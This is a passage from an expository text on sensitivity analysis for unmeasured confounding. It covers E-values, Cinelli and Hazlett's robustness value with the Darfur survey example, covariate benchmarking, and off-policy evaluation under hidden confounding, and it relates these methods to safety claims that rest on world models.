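Researchers adopted the E-value quickly, and objections followed. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, argued that it adds no information to the risk ratio, because the two are almost linearly related. Above a risk ratio of about 2, the E-value is very close to twice the risk ratio, minus 0.5.

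VanderWeele and colleagues accept that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio, but defend it as one that few people can do in their heads. They imagine two studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals that start at 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat the two as similar evidence. The E-values for the intervals are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders linked to both exposure and outcome by risk ratios of 1.49 are noticeably rarer than those with links of 1.24. This is a fair answer to the charge that the E-value is useless. But because it is only a transformation, the E-value contains no information about how well a study was designed, so it cannot replace an argument about which confounders are likely.

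Ioannidis and colleagues also thought E-values could be too reassuring. If a study leaves out dozens of confounders, their combined links may exceed a large E-value even when each link is modest. Greenland argued in 2020 that E-values could be too alarming, because unmeasured factors often overlap with strong ones already adjusted for, such as age and sex. In 2021, MacLehose and colleagues went further and called E-values for entirely unsuspected confounders "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia", since such confounders have hardly ever overturned a plausible association.

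In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland (2022) tried to show that both sides were partly right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to examine whether those who had used anti-inflammatory painkillers before their diagnosis were more likely to develop depression, anxiety or stress disorders after it. The data included 14 background variables, such as age, type of cancer and marital status. For the exercise, they assumed that these were the only confounders, so they could leave some out and compare the E-value with the true bias.

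With all 14 variables included, the risk ratio was 1.15. With none, it was 1.24, a bias of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the true links of the omitted variables were 9.93 with painkiller use and 261 with the psychiatric disorders, so anyone who thought links above 1.79 unlikely would have badly underestimated the confounders. Someone who knew the true links would still have badly overestimated the possible bias, because dividing 1.24 by the bias factor gives a lower limit of 0.13 for the true ratio.

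The links are so large because they compare extremes. Some combination of the 14 variables carries a very high risk and another a very low risk, and the ratio between them is enormous even if hardly anyone has either combination. Adjusting for the five most influential variables brought the bias below 1%, but the lower bound did not rise above 1 until the analysis included 11 of the 14.

VanderWeele and colleagues had already proposed a way around this problem. An analyst only needs to bring the estimate close enough to the truth, say within 3%, so the relevant links are those of the crudest version of the confounders that would do this. In their example, a confounder that can take any whole-number value has an infinite link with exposure and a link of 55.6 with the outcome. Grouping its values into five categories reduces the links to 2.17 and 1.55, and adjusting for the grouped version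 leaves a bias of less than 1%. Sjölander and Greenland accept that such grouping can shrink the links greatly, but doubt that anyone can guess the links of a hypothetical grouping of unmeasured variables. Their doubt seems justified, because the proposal shows that a modest E-value can be informative in principle but gives little help in deciding whether it is informative in a particular study.

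VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that it may be time to look for better data if the unmeasured factors could plausibly raise the risk fivefold. Sjölander and Greenland disagree, replying that fivefold or stronger links are common even where the bias is small, as in the Swedish records, and should not by themselves stop an analysis.

The E-value is less disputed when the concern is a single suspected factor, such as smoking in the breastfeeding study. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, say the method is most helpful in that situation, or when a study has adjusted for every known confounder. Sjölander and Greenland agree in principle, though they think such studies are uncommon. A large E-value can be enough to dismiss the concern about one named factor.

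The objection about many confounders matters most for safety claims. Overestimating a bias may lead someone to reject a safe drug, which is a loss, but underestimating it may lead someone to approve a harmful one. A world model can likewise omit many pathways at once. Even if no single pathway is strong enough to break the safety claim, all of them together might be.

### How researchers use the number

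Blum, Tan and Ioannidis surveyed the 87 papers that had reported E-values by the end of 2018 in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020). Only 14 concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings, and only 19 compared their E-values with how strong confounders in their field were likely to be. The median E-value was 1.82 where authors thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the size of the E-value apparently had little influence on their conclusions.

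VanderWeele and Mathur reply that the E-values for the confidence intervals do differ in the expected direction, with medians of 1.49 and 1.28. They also note that 52 of the 69 papers without E-values in the survey's comparison group did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. But they concede that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate, and they suspect that researchers tend to report E-values when the numbers are favorable. They propose that journals require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study.

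VanderWeele and Ding deliberately proposed no cut-off, but some researchers use one. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a paper on cannabis and birth defects, states that E-values above 1.25 are generally considered to indicate causal effects. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.04, so by this standard almost any association would count as causal.

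More recent papers differ in how much they conclude from E-values. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* (2026) reports E-values of 3.08 for one estimate and 1.54 for its confidence interval, and cites them as evidence that its findings are robust. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (2026) reports corresponding E-values of 1.63 and 1.16 for a class of diabetes drugs, calls the robustness of the interval "only modest", and cautions against treating an E-value as evidence of causality.

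VanderWeele and Mathur ask researchers to report the E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, to discuss which specific confounders might be missing, and to compare the E-value with the measured strength of known factors. *Contextualizing E-values for Interpretable Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding Analyses* (2020) builds the last comparison into the method, using the study's measured variables as benchmarks.

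## Partial R², the robustness value and benchmarks

The E-value suits studies that report a risk ratio. Many studies instead report a regression coefficient, which for a yes-or-no treatment is the average difference in a score between treated and untreated people who are alike on the measured variables. For these studies, *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) measures a confounder's strength by the share of variance it explains. It also gives a rule for comparing that strength with that of a measured variable, which helps with the step that Cornfield left to judgement.

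### Impact times imbalance

Their running example is Hazlett's study of the violence in Darfur. In 2003 and 2004 the Sudanese government and an allied militia, the Janjaweed, attacked villages there, killing an estimated 200,000 people. Hazlett used a 2009 survey of Darfur refugees in eastern Chad to study whether being injured made people more or less willing to make peace. The sample is 1,276 people who had been in their villages during an attack, and the outcome is an index of pro-peace attitudes from 0 to 1.

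Hazlett argues that, among people of the same village and gender, injury was close to random. Government aircraft dropped crude bombs that nobody could aim at a particular person, and the Janjaweed militia knew almost nothing about individual villagers. The main exception is that the militia singled out women for sexual violence. The regression therefore adjusts for village and gender, and also for age, occupation, household size and past voting. Injured people score 0.097 higher on the peace index than comparable uninjured people. The standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved the estimate, is 0.023.

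A critic might object that bombs fell more often on the centre of a village, and that people who lived there held different views all along. The survey has no record of where in the village people lived. Write Y for the outcome, D for the treatment, X for the measured variables and Z for the omitted one. The regression that the researcher would like to run is

Y = τD + βX + γZ + error

Without Z, the coefficient on D absorbs part of Z's contribution, and the estimate of τ is wrong by

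bias = γ × δ

This is the omitted variable bias formula. Cinelli and Hazlett call γ the confounder's impact, which is how much the outcome differs with each unit of Z. They call δ its imbalance, which is how much Z differs between treated and untreated people who are alike on X. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the peace index by 0.097 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.39, to account for the whole estimate. Such a large gap in attitudes is hard to believe in small villages whose centres differ little from their edges.

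The formula is easy to use for a yes-or-no factor like this one, but awkward for a factor with no natural unit, such as political attitudes, because doubling the scale halves the impact and doubles the imbalance. It also does not extend easily to several confounders at once, and it does not show how confounding affects the confidence interval.

### Shares of variance

Cinelli and Hazlett solve these problems by replacing γ and δ with two partial R² values, which have no units. A variable's partial R² is the share of the remaining variance that it explains once the other variables are accounted for. If the measured variables explain 50% of the variance in the outcome, and adding Z raises the total to 60%, then Z explains 10 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so its partial R² is 20%.

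Let R²_D be the confounder's partial R² with the treatment, given the measured variables. Let R²_Y be its partial R² with the outcome, given the measured variables and the treatment. Rewriting impact and imbalance as correlations gives

size of bias = SE × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D ÷ (1 − R²_D))

SE is the standard error of the estimate, and df is the regression's degrees of freedom, the number of people minus the number of coefficients (df = 783 in the Darfur study). Regression software reports both, so readers can do the calculation for a published study without its data.

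Suppose a confounder explains 10% of the remaining variance in injury and 15% of the remaining variance in attitudes. The bias is then 0.083, which cuts the Darfur estimate from 0.097 to 0.014. The t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, falls from 4.18 to 0.62. This is below the usual significance threshold of about 1.96, so the remaining effect would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

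A confounder's link with the treatment can increase the bias more than its link with the outcome, because R²_D ÷ (1 − R²_D) grows without limit as R²_D approaches 1, while R²_Y cannot exceed 1. A confounder that almost determines who gets the treatment can therefore cause a very large bias even if it has only a modest link with the outcome. If the confounder has little to do with the treatment, the bias is limited even when it predicts the outcome perfectly.

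### The robustness value

To get a single number, set both partial R² values equal to V and ask when the bias is as large as the estimate. Dividing the estimate by SE × √df gives f, which equals the t-value divided by √df. The condition becomes

V ÷ √(1 − V) = f

V² + f²V − f² = 0

V = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

We can ignore the quadratic's other solution because it is negative. V is the robustness value. A confounder whose partial R² with both the treatment and the outcome equals V would be just strong enough to reduce the estimate to zero.

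For the Darfur study, f is 4.18 ÷ √783, or 0.149, and the robustness value is 13.9%. A confounder that explains 13.9% of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes could reduce the estimate to zero, but one that explains less of both could not. If a confounder explains more than 13.9% of one and less than 13.9% of the other, the analyst needs the full formula, as in the example with 10% and 15%.

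A weaker confounder could make the result statistically insignificant without cancelling it. To find how much weaker, we subtract the amount needed for significance, 1.96 ÷ √782 = 0.070, from f. Putting the remaining 0.079 into the same equation gives a robustness value of 7.6% at the 5% level.

Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which the confounder explains all of the remaining variance in attitudes (R²_Y = 1). Such a confounder cancels the estimate when R²_D ÷ (1 − R²_D) equals f², which happens when R²_D is 2.2%. This is also the partial R² of the treatment with the outcome, which is the share of the variance left over by the measured variables that injury explains. An analyst who has no idea what else shapes attitudes towards peace can therefore still conclude that confounding doesn't account for the whole estimate, but only if they can rule out any hidden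 factor that explains as much as 2.2% of the remaining variance in injury.

As with Rosenbaum's design sensitivity, a larger sample helps only up to a point. If the relationships in the data stay the same, the t-value and √df grow together, so f hardly changes. More interviews would bring the 7.6% closer to 13.9% but would not raise the 13.9%. Because the t-value grows with the sample, Cinelli and Hazlett reject an earlier proposal to use it to describe a confounder's strength. A t-value of 200 means the confounder explains nearly all the remaining variance in a regression with 100 degrees of freedom, but less than half a percent of it in one with 10 million.

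One aim of the robustness value was to make sensitivity analysis routine. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that clearly described a strategy for drawing causal conclusions without a randomized experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

### Many confounders acting together

Critics of the E-value worried that dozens of modest confounders might together be strong enough to overturn a result. The partial R² version can treat any number of confounders as one. If location, wealth and political attitudes all confound the Darfur study, an analyst can combine them into a single score, weighting each by its coefficient in the full regression for the outcome. Omitting this score causes exactly the same bias as omitting all three.

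The score predicts the outcome as well as the three factors do together, but it predicts the treatment no better than they do, and usually worse, because its weights are chosen to best predict the outcome. The bias from all three is therefore at most what the formula gives for one confounder with their joint partial R² values. The factors can include squares and products, so this bound also covers confounders that interact or have nonlinear effects.

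This does answer the critics, but the analyst has to judge the joint strength of all the omitted factors. Ten unrelated factors that each explain 1.4% of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes would together explain about 14%. If they all biased the estimate in the same direction, they could reduce it to zero, even though each alone is far below the robustness value.

Joint strength is easier to think about in terms of partial R² than risk ratios. A risk ratio can be enormous because of combinations of traits that hardly anyone has, as in the Swedish records. Partial R² is a share of variance, so it gives such combinations little weight and cannot exceed 100%.

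### Gender or village

Whether 13.9% is reassuring depends on how strong a real confounder might be. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing it with a benchmark, a measured variable whose importance the researcher understands. A confounder is "k times as strong as gender" if it explains k times the share that gender does of the variance that the other measured variables leave over. The multiple can differ for treatment and outcome, but analysts often use the same k for both. For the link with treatment, the rule is

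R²_D = k × (gender's partial R² with treatment) ÷ (1 − gender's partial R² with treatment)

A longer formula gives an upper limit for the confounder's link with the outcome. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 0.9% of the remaining variance in injury and at most 12.5% of the remaining variance in attitudes.

Gender is a sensible benchmark because attackers could see it at a glance and are known to have acted on it. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett try several benchmarks on the same regression in the tutorial for *sensemakr*, the software that carries out these calculations.

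| Benchmark | Strength of confounder relative to benchmark | Remaining estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 times | 0.075 |
| Gender | 2 times | 0.053 |
| Gender | 3 times | 0.030 |
| Gender and past voting together | 3 times | 0.024 |
| Village | 0.1 times | 0.02 |
| Village | 0.2 times | −0.068 |
| Village | 0.3 times | −0.17 |

A confounder three times as strong as gender would make the estimate statistically insignificant, with a t-value of 1.63, but would leave it positive. Even a confounder that explained all the remaining variance in attitudes would have to be more than twice as strongly linked to injury as gender is to reduce the estimate to zero. The finding looks sturdy when gender is the benchmark, but a confounder only a fifth as strong as village would reverse the estimate's sign, so that injury would appear to make people less willing to make peace.

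Both calculations are correct, so the conclusion depends on the choice of benchmark. Cinelli and colleagues defend using gender. They acknowledge that attackers targeted some villages with more violence than others, but the regression already adjusts for village, and they argue that it is hard to imagine anything within a village that matters even a tenth as much as the village itself. This argument relies on knowledge of how the attacks happened, so someone who doubts their account of the attacks has no reason to accept the benchmark.

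The village benchmark is also suspect for a statistical reason. It consists of 485 yes-or-no variables for 1,276 people, so villages average fewer than three people each. With groups that small, even a random grouping would appear to explain about 38% of the variance in injury. All the measured variables together explain 43%, and the standard correction for the number of variables cuts that to about 7%. But a confounder "a fifth as strong as village" would have to explain about 14% of the remaining variance in injury, which makes it much stronger than the description suggests.

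A more tempting error is to pick a weak benchmark, which lets a researcher truthfully report that the result survives a confounder several times as strong. Cinelli and Hazlett warn against this and ask researchers to show that their benchmarks are among the strongest predictors of treatment or outcome. They also set no threshold for an adequate robustness value because, as with any tipping point, its meaning depends on how the comparison arose. Anyone who compares an omitted pathway with the pathways in a world model will have to defend the choice of benchmark in the same way.

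### Why an informal benchmark misleads

Several methods from before 2020 used a simpler comparison, in which the analyst read a measured variable's partial R² values straight from the regressions and assumed the confounder had the same values. Cinelli and Hazlett use a simulation to show that this can give the wrong answer even when the analyst is right about how strong the confounder is.

In the simulation, two independent traits, X and Z, are equally important. The treatment is X + Z plus random noise, and the outcome is X + Z plus separate random noise, so the treatment has no effect. An analyst who can measure X but not Z estimates an effect of 0.5.

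Suppose the analyst correctly believes that Z is exactly as strong as X. In the regressions, X explains 33% of the variance in treatment and 10% of the outcome variance that treatment leaves unexplained. Using those values for Z in the bias formula reduces the estimate only to 0.31. The analyst would conclude that a confounder as strong as X could not explain away the result, even though Z does.

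The comparison is wrong in two places, the first being the link with treatment. X, Z and the noise each contribute a third of the variance in treatment. After the regression adjusts for X, only Z and the noise remain, so Z explains half of the remaining variance. The formal rule corrects for this by dividing ⅓ by ⅔, which gives ½.

The second problem arises because X and Z both influence treatment, which makes treatment a collider. Among people with the same level of treatment, those with a high X tend to have a low Z, since otherwise their treatment level would be higher. When the regression omits Z, these low values offset part of the effect of X. The estimated coefficient on X is then 0.5 instead of the true 1, and X appears to explain 10% of the remaining variance in the outcome. Z, which has the same true effect, would explain 33%.

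With the correct values of 50% and 33%, the bias formula gives exactly 0.5, and the estimated effect falls to zero. The informal method's error grows with the benchmark's link to treatment, so the method is least reliable for strong predictors of treatment, which make the most persuasive benchmarks. In the Darfur study, gender is so weakly linked to injury that the correction barely matters, raising the outcome share from 10.7% to 12.5%.

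### Controls related to the confounder

The robustness value holds whether or not the confounder is related to the measured variables. But formal benchmarking assumes the confounder is unrelated to them, and *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis* (Basu, 2023) shows that the method fails without this assumption. The analyst needs an upper limit on the confounder's link with treatment, but the comparison with a measured variable may then give only a lower limit.

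The error can be large. Suppose a measured trait and a hidden trait have equal effects on treatment, and chance adds as much variation as either of them. The traits have a correlation of −0.8, so they mostly offset each other, and each alone explains only about 3% of the variance in treatment. A benchmark with k = 1 would put the hidden trait's partial R² at about 3%. But among people with the same value of the measured trait, nothing offsets the hidden trait, and it explains 26% of the remaining variance.

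Cinelli and Hazlett avoid the problem by considering only the part of the confounder that the measured variables cannot predict, which is unrelated to them by construction. This is mathematically sound, but it makes the confounder's strength harder to judge. In a study of whether education raises wages, for example, researchers often worry about unmeasured ability. They would have to judge the strength of what remains of ability after subtracting everything that parents' education and the other controls predict. Basu (2023), in *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias*, accepts this approach but doubts that researchers can easily judge such a remainder reliably. Basu also finds that the conclusion can depend on whether one compares total or partial R² values. In the paper's examples, total R² gives the more cautious answer.

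Economists more often use a method that Emily Oster published in 2019, building on work by Altonji, Elder and Taber. Its central number, delta, is meant to measure how strongly the hidden variables are related to treatment compared with the measured ones. Researchers calculate the delta that would reduce their estimate to zero, and commonly treat a result as robust if that delta exceeds 1. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025), Diegert, Masten and Poirier found 19 papers from 2024 and 2025 in the top five economics journals that discuss Oster's method, and 12 of them apply it numerically.

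Cinelli and Hazlett show that delta also depends on how the variables are related to the outcome, so it does not measure what its users think it does. In their example, a hidden variable has half the effect of a measured one on both treatment and outcome, so it explains only a quarter as much variance. Delta is still 1, which users would read as "equally strong".

Diegert and colleagues test such measures more generally. They imagine a large pool of variables and randomly select half for the researcher to observe. The hidden half is then about as important as the observed half, so a measure of their relative importance should be close to 1. It should be higher if the researcher observes fewer than half and lower if the researcher observes more. Oster's delta fails both tests. Even with an equal split, it can approach any number unless the controls are unrelated to the omitted variables. Cinelli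 and Hazlett's measures pass both tests, as do the ones Diegert and colleagues propose. Real researchers don't choose variables at random, and they often try to measure the most important ones first. The exercise can therefore show that a measure has the wrong reference point, but not that 1 is a plausible value in any given study.

Another response is to build the comparison with measured variables into the definition of strength, an approach known as a calibrated sensitivity model. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, do this without restricting how the controls and the omitted variables are related. They divide the variation in treatment that comes from hidden variables by the variation that comes from measured ones, using standard deviations. If the hidden variables may have any effect at all on the outcome, the tipping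 point for this ratio is

√(P ÷ (P + M ÷ (1 − M)))

P is the partial R² of the treatment with the outcome, and M is the share of variance in treatment that the measured variables explain. The tipping point falls as M rises, because a hidden variable of a given relative strength is stronger in absolute terms when the measured variables explain more of the treatment. In the Darfur study, P is 2.2% and M is 43%, which gives a tipping point of about 17%. Correcting for the large number of village variables reduces M to 7% and raises the tipping point to about 48%.

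Diegert and colleagues apply their method to a study by Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, which examined whether US counties that spent more decades on the frontier between 1790 and 1890 are more opposed to government intervention today. Bazzi and colleagues used Oster's method and concluded that omitted variables were unlikely to explain any of their results. Diegert and colleagues found errors in those calculations, but every delta remained well above 1 in absolute value after they corrected the errors.

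Diegert and colleagues' own measure separates the results into two groups. To overturn the result for the Republican share of the presidential vote, hidden variables would have to be 80.4% as strongly related to frontier history as the study's geographic and climate variables are. For the share of people who want to cut spending on the poor, 2.81% would be enough. To judge these numbers, Diegert and colleagues compare the strength of each of the ten variables' relationship to frontier history with that of the other nine. Only one of the ten has a ratio above 80.4% in the voting analysis, but all ten have ratios above 2.81% in the spending analysis.

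The tipping point for the spending result rises to 54.1% if one also limits how strongly the hidden variables may affect the outcome, but this is still below the ratios for half of the measured variables. Much of the result's apparent fragility therefore came from allowing any effect on the outcome, though it remains less secure than the voting result. Diegert and colleagues stress that none of this limits the true strength of the hidden variables, which could be stronger than every measured one.

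### Beyond linear regression

Many researchers now estimate causal effects with machine-learning methods, which can fit curved relationships and interactions that a linear regression would miss. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2022) extends the omitted variable bias formula to these methods. Its bounds apply to average treatment effects, effects within subgroups, and the effects of policies that change the mix of people's characteristics.

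The bias again depends on two shares of variation. The first is how much the omitted variables would add to the prediction of the outcome. These estimators in effect weight each person to make the treated and untreated groups comparable, so the second share, which replaces the link with treatment, is how much of the variation in those weights would come from the omitted variables. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower ones would be valid for confounders of the same strength. Flexible methods can reduce errors in adjusting for the measured variables, but they cannot recover a variable missing from the data, so the analyst still has to judge how strong it might be.

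### Measuring hidden confounding against trials

A randomized trial can replace part of this judgement with evidence. Hidden confounding should not affect the trial, so if the trial and an observational study estimate the same effect in comparable people, a difference too large to be chance must come from bias in the observational study. In the vitamin C comparison, for example, the later trials showed that the unexplained difference in survival was due to bias.

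De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, turn this principle into a statistical test that compares an observational study with a trial to check whether confounding in the study exceeds a given strength. An analyst can repeat the test at increasing strengths, and the largest strength that the test rejects as too weak is a lower bound on the true strength. De Bartolomeis and colleagues evaluated the test on synthetic and partly synthetic data. In a real-world example, they used the bound to correctly identify both the presence and the absence of hidden confounding.

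In Cinelli and Hazlett's simulation, the true effect is zero, so the whole observational estimate of 0.5 is bias. The estimate's robustness value is 43%, so at least one of the confounder's two links must have a partial R² of 43% or more. The actual values are 50% and 33%.

The bound is only a lower bound because strong confounders can cancel out. If one hidden factor raises the estimate and another lowers it by the same amount, the observational estimate will match the trial's and the bound will be zero. The same two factors may not cancel in another hospital or for another outcome. The comparison can also overstate confounding, because trials often recruit younger or healthier people than those in medical records. If the treatment works differently for them, the two estimates will differ even without any confounding.

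## Confounders, omitted pathways and guarantees learned from records

A randomized trial removes confounding, but not every problem that a missing variable can cause. In the acid plant, an unmeasured cracking pipe would not bias a trial, but it would invalidate a safety proof whose world model omits it.

### Common causes and intermediate steps

Suppose records from many acid plants show more spills where the controller switches the pump rapidly. One explanation is a confounder. Operators may prefer rapid switching at plants where demand for acid is erratic, and erratic demand may itself cause spills:

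rapid switching ← erratic demand → spill

In an omitted pathway, the arrows run differently:

rapid switching → cracked pipe → spill

Erratic demand comes before the switching and creates an association that the switching did not cause, whereas the cracked pipe is part of the switching's effect.

Suppose a company chooses between rapid and smooth control at each of 2,000 plants by tossing a coin. Within a year, 30 of the 1,000 rapid plants spill acid, compared with 10 of the 1,000 smooth ones. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on demand, the company can conclude that rapid switching adds about 2 percentage points of risk. That estimate is unbiased even if nobody has looked at the pipes, because the company counts every spill, whatever route the acid took. Adjusting for cracked pipes would make the estimate worse, since it would remove the harm that rapid switching does through them.

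The missing variable matters once the estimate is applied under new conditions. Suppose all 20 extra spills happened at the 100 rapid plants that had old pipes. Rapid switching then adds 20 points of risk at a plant with old pipes and none elsewhere. An engineer who applies the trial's average of 2 points to a plant with old pipes will underestimate the added risk by a factor of ten.

Omitted pathways also matter when engineers assemble a model from parts, which they often have to do. To show with 95% confidence that a plant spills acid less than once in 10,000 years, a company would need about 30,000 plant-years of operation without a spill. Engineers therefore combine what they know about the pump, the sensors and the tank to calculate the risk of an overflow. Each part of the model may rest on a flawless experiment, but the calculated risk leaves out any acid that escapes through the pipe.

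A world model learned from records can also be confounded. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) points out that the usual learning methods then fail at a basic level. They capture what tended to follow an action when the original decision-makers chose it, which can differ from what would follow if a new system chose it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers the case where a hidden variable influences both the actions and the rewards in the records, and the system then operates in a different setting.

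### Safety estimated from logged decisions

The causal tools apply without change to estimating a policy's safety from past decisions whose reasons nobody fully recorded. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Testing a new policy on patients may be dangerous, so researchers use hospital records to estimate how it would perform, a technique called off-policy evaluation. Much of this work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn which actions lead to rewards.

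A common method is to reweight the records. Suppose the new policy would give a drug to everyone, and doctors gave it to a quarter of the patients with a certain set of symptoms. Each of those treated patients then counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar patients who did not get the drug. This works only if the treated patients resemble the untreated ones in everything else that affects the outcome. But doctors also act on what they see and hear at the bedside, and little of that reaches the electronic record.

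The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone replacement therapy in both an observational study and a randomized trial. As Kallus and Zhou (2018) recount in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, the observational study suggested that hormones cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but investigators had to stop the hormone arm of the trial early because of a dangerous rise in the same disease. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. A common explanation for the conflicting results is that the women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better.

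Kallus and Zhou used both studies to test a more cautious way of learning a policy. Their algorithm searches for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over giving hormones to no one. The worst case covers all hidden confounding up to a chosen strength. They trained the algorithm on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated the resulting policies on 13,594 women from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, plus an artificial bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits.

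With a medium-sized bonus, standard methods produced policies that did worse than treating nobody. The cautious policies did better than treating nobody, at least for moderate assumed strengths of confounding. With a large bonus, treating most women was best, and the cautious method fell short because its policies treated too few. Caution can therefore worsen results, by an amount that depends on how much confounding the analyst guards against.

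### The marginal sensitivity model

Kallus and Zhou measure the strength of confounding with the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It compares two versions of a patient's odds of treatment. The recorded odds depend only on what is in the records, while the full odds also take the hidden variable into account. The model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ (full odds) ÷ (recorded odds) ≤ Λ

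At Λ = 1 the hidden variable had no influence on the decisions. At Λ = 2 it could at most double or halve a patient's odds of treatment. (This Λ is unrelated to the one that helped to split Rosenbaum's Γ into two links, and some of the papers below write it as Γ.)

Rosenbaum's Γ, by contrast, compares the odds of two similar patients. If one patient's odds are twice the recorded odds and the other's are half, the two differ by a factor of four. Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, shows that a limit of Λ implies Rosenbaum's model with Γ = Λ². Conversely, a limit of Γ implies the marginal model with Λ = Γ.

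A limit on the odds also limits how wrong the weights can be. Let p be the recorded probability of the action that a patient received. In the form that Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, use, the correct weight equals the weight from the records multiplied by a correction between

p + (1 − p)/Λ and p + (1 − p)Λ

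Suppose doctors gave a drug to half of a group of similar patients, and 10% of the treated patients died. At Λ = 2, the correction for each treated patient lies between 0.75 and 1.5. In the worst case it is 1.5 for every patient who died, so up to 15% might die if everyone took the drug. The corrections must average 1, so the survivors' corrections are slightly below 1.

If the hospital tolerates a death rate of 12%, the tipping point is Λ = 1.4, where 0.5 + 0.5Λ reaches 1.2 and the claim that the drug is safe enough fails.

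Λ cannot be determined from the data, so the analyst has to judge what value is plausible. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves this to the prior beliefs of policymakers. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe using a measured variable as a benchmark. If smoking shifts the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5, an analyst who doubts that any hidden variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking might choose Λ = 3. Kallus and Zhou similarly drop each measured variable in turn and see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, age was a notably strong predictor of treatment, so their benchmark relies on the judgement that no hidden variable matters as much as age.

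A better method can reduce the loss in performance from choosing a high Λ. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive sharp bounds on a policy's performance and a way to estimate them with as little statistical noise as possible. They compared their method with others on simulated data, where they set the true strength of confounding and gave that value to the two cautious methods. The table shows how much each method's policy improved on assigning treatment at random.

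| True strength of confounding (Λ) | Standard method (doubly robust) | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The standard method was slightly better than the cautious ones when confounding was weak, but barely better than chance when it was strong. Analysts never know the true strength in practice, so Hess and colleagues also tested their method with wrong values of Λ, the assumed strength. When the true strength was 7, their method with Λ set to 100 still clearly beat the standard one.

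They also tested their method on data from a real stroke trial, which they deliberately confounded by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removing the blood-pressure readings. At Λ = 24, their method found the best policy of those they compared. It did poorly only when Λ was very small.

### Many decisions in a row

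Doctors treat most patients more than once, and a controller may issue thousands of commands a day. The standard method for evaluating a policy over T decisions multiplies T weights together, one for each decision. If a hidden variable can make each weight wrong by a factor of up to Λ, it can make the product wrong by a factor of up to Λ^T. For Λ = 1.2 and T = 20, that factor is about 38.

The full factor of Λ applies to actions that were rare in the records. If every recorded action had a probability of one half, the correction at Λ = 1.2 is a factor of at most 1.1 per decision, which compounds to as much as 6.7 over 20 decisions. Hidden influences that hardly matter for a single decision can therefore ruin an estimate for a long sequence.

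The tipping point shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a safety claim would still hold if the risk were ten times the estimate. With one decision, the claim is guaranteed for any Λ up to 10. With 20 decisions, multiplying the weights guarantees it only up to Λ = 1.12.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the error itself, not just the bound on it, grows this fast. A hidden coin flip decides whether an episode ends well or badly, and the actions do not affect the outcome. At each step the decision-maker either acts or does not. Suppose the odds of acting are 1.2 to 1 when the episode is going to end well, and 1 to 1.2 when it is going to end badly.

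Among the episodes in which the decision-maker acts at all 20 steps, good endings then outnumber bad ones by 38 to 1. Off-policy evaluation would estimate that always acting leads to a good ending about 97% of the time. The true figure is 50%, and no amount of data would correct the error.

Long sequences make estimation difficult even without confounding. In this example, only about 1 episode in 360,000 contains 20 actions in a row, so almost no records match the policy of always acting. In their simulations, Namkoong and colleagues found that such mismatches made estimation difficult beyond about 10 steps.

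### Assumptions that restore useful bounds

The error grows so quickly because hidden bias can enter at every decision and because one hidden factor can push every decision in the same direction. Researchers have obtained much tighter bounds by ruling out one or the other.

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden bias affects only one decision, and that the analyst knows which. They argue that this is realistic for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives at the hospital, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the first dose of antibiotics. After that, a trained team mostly follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

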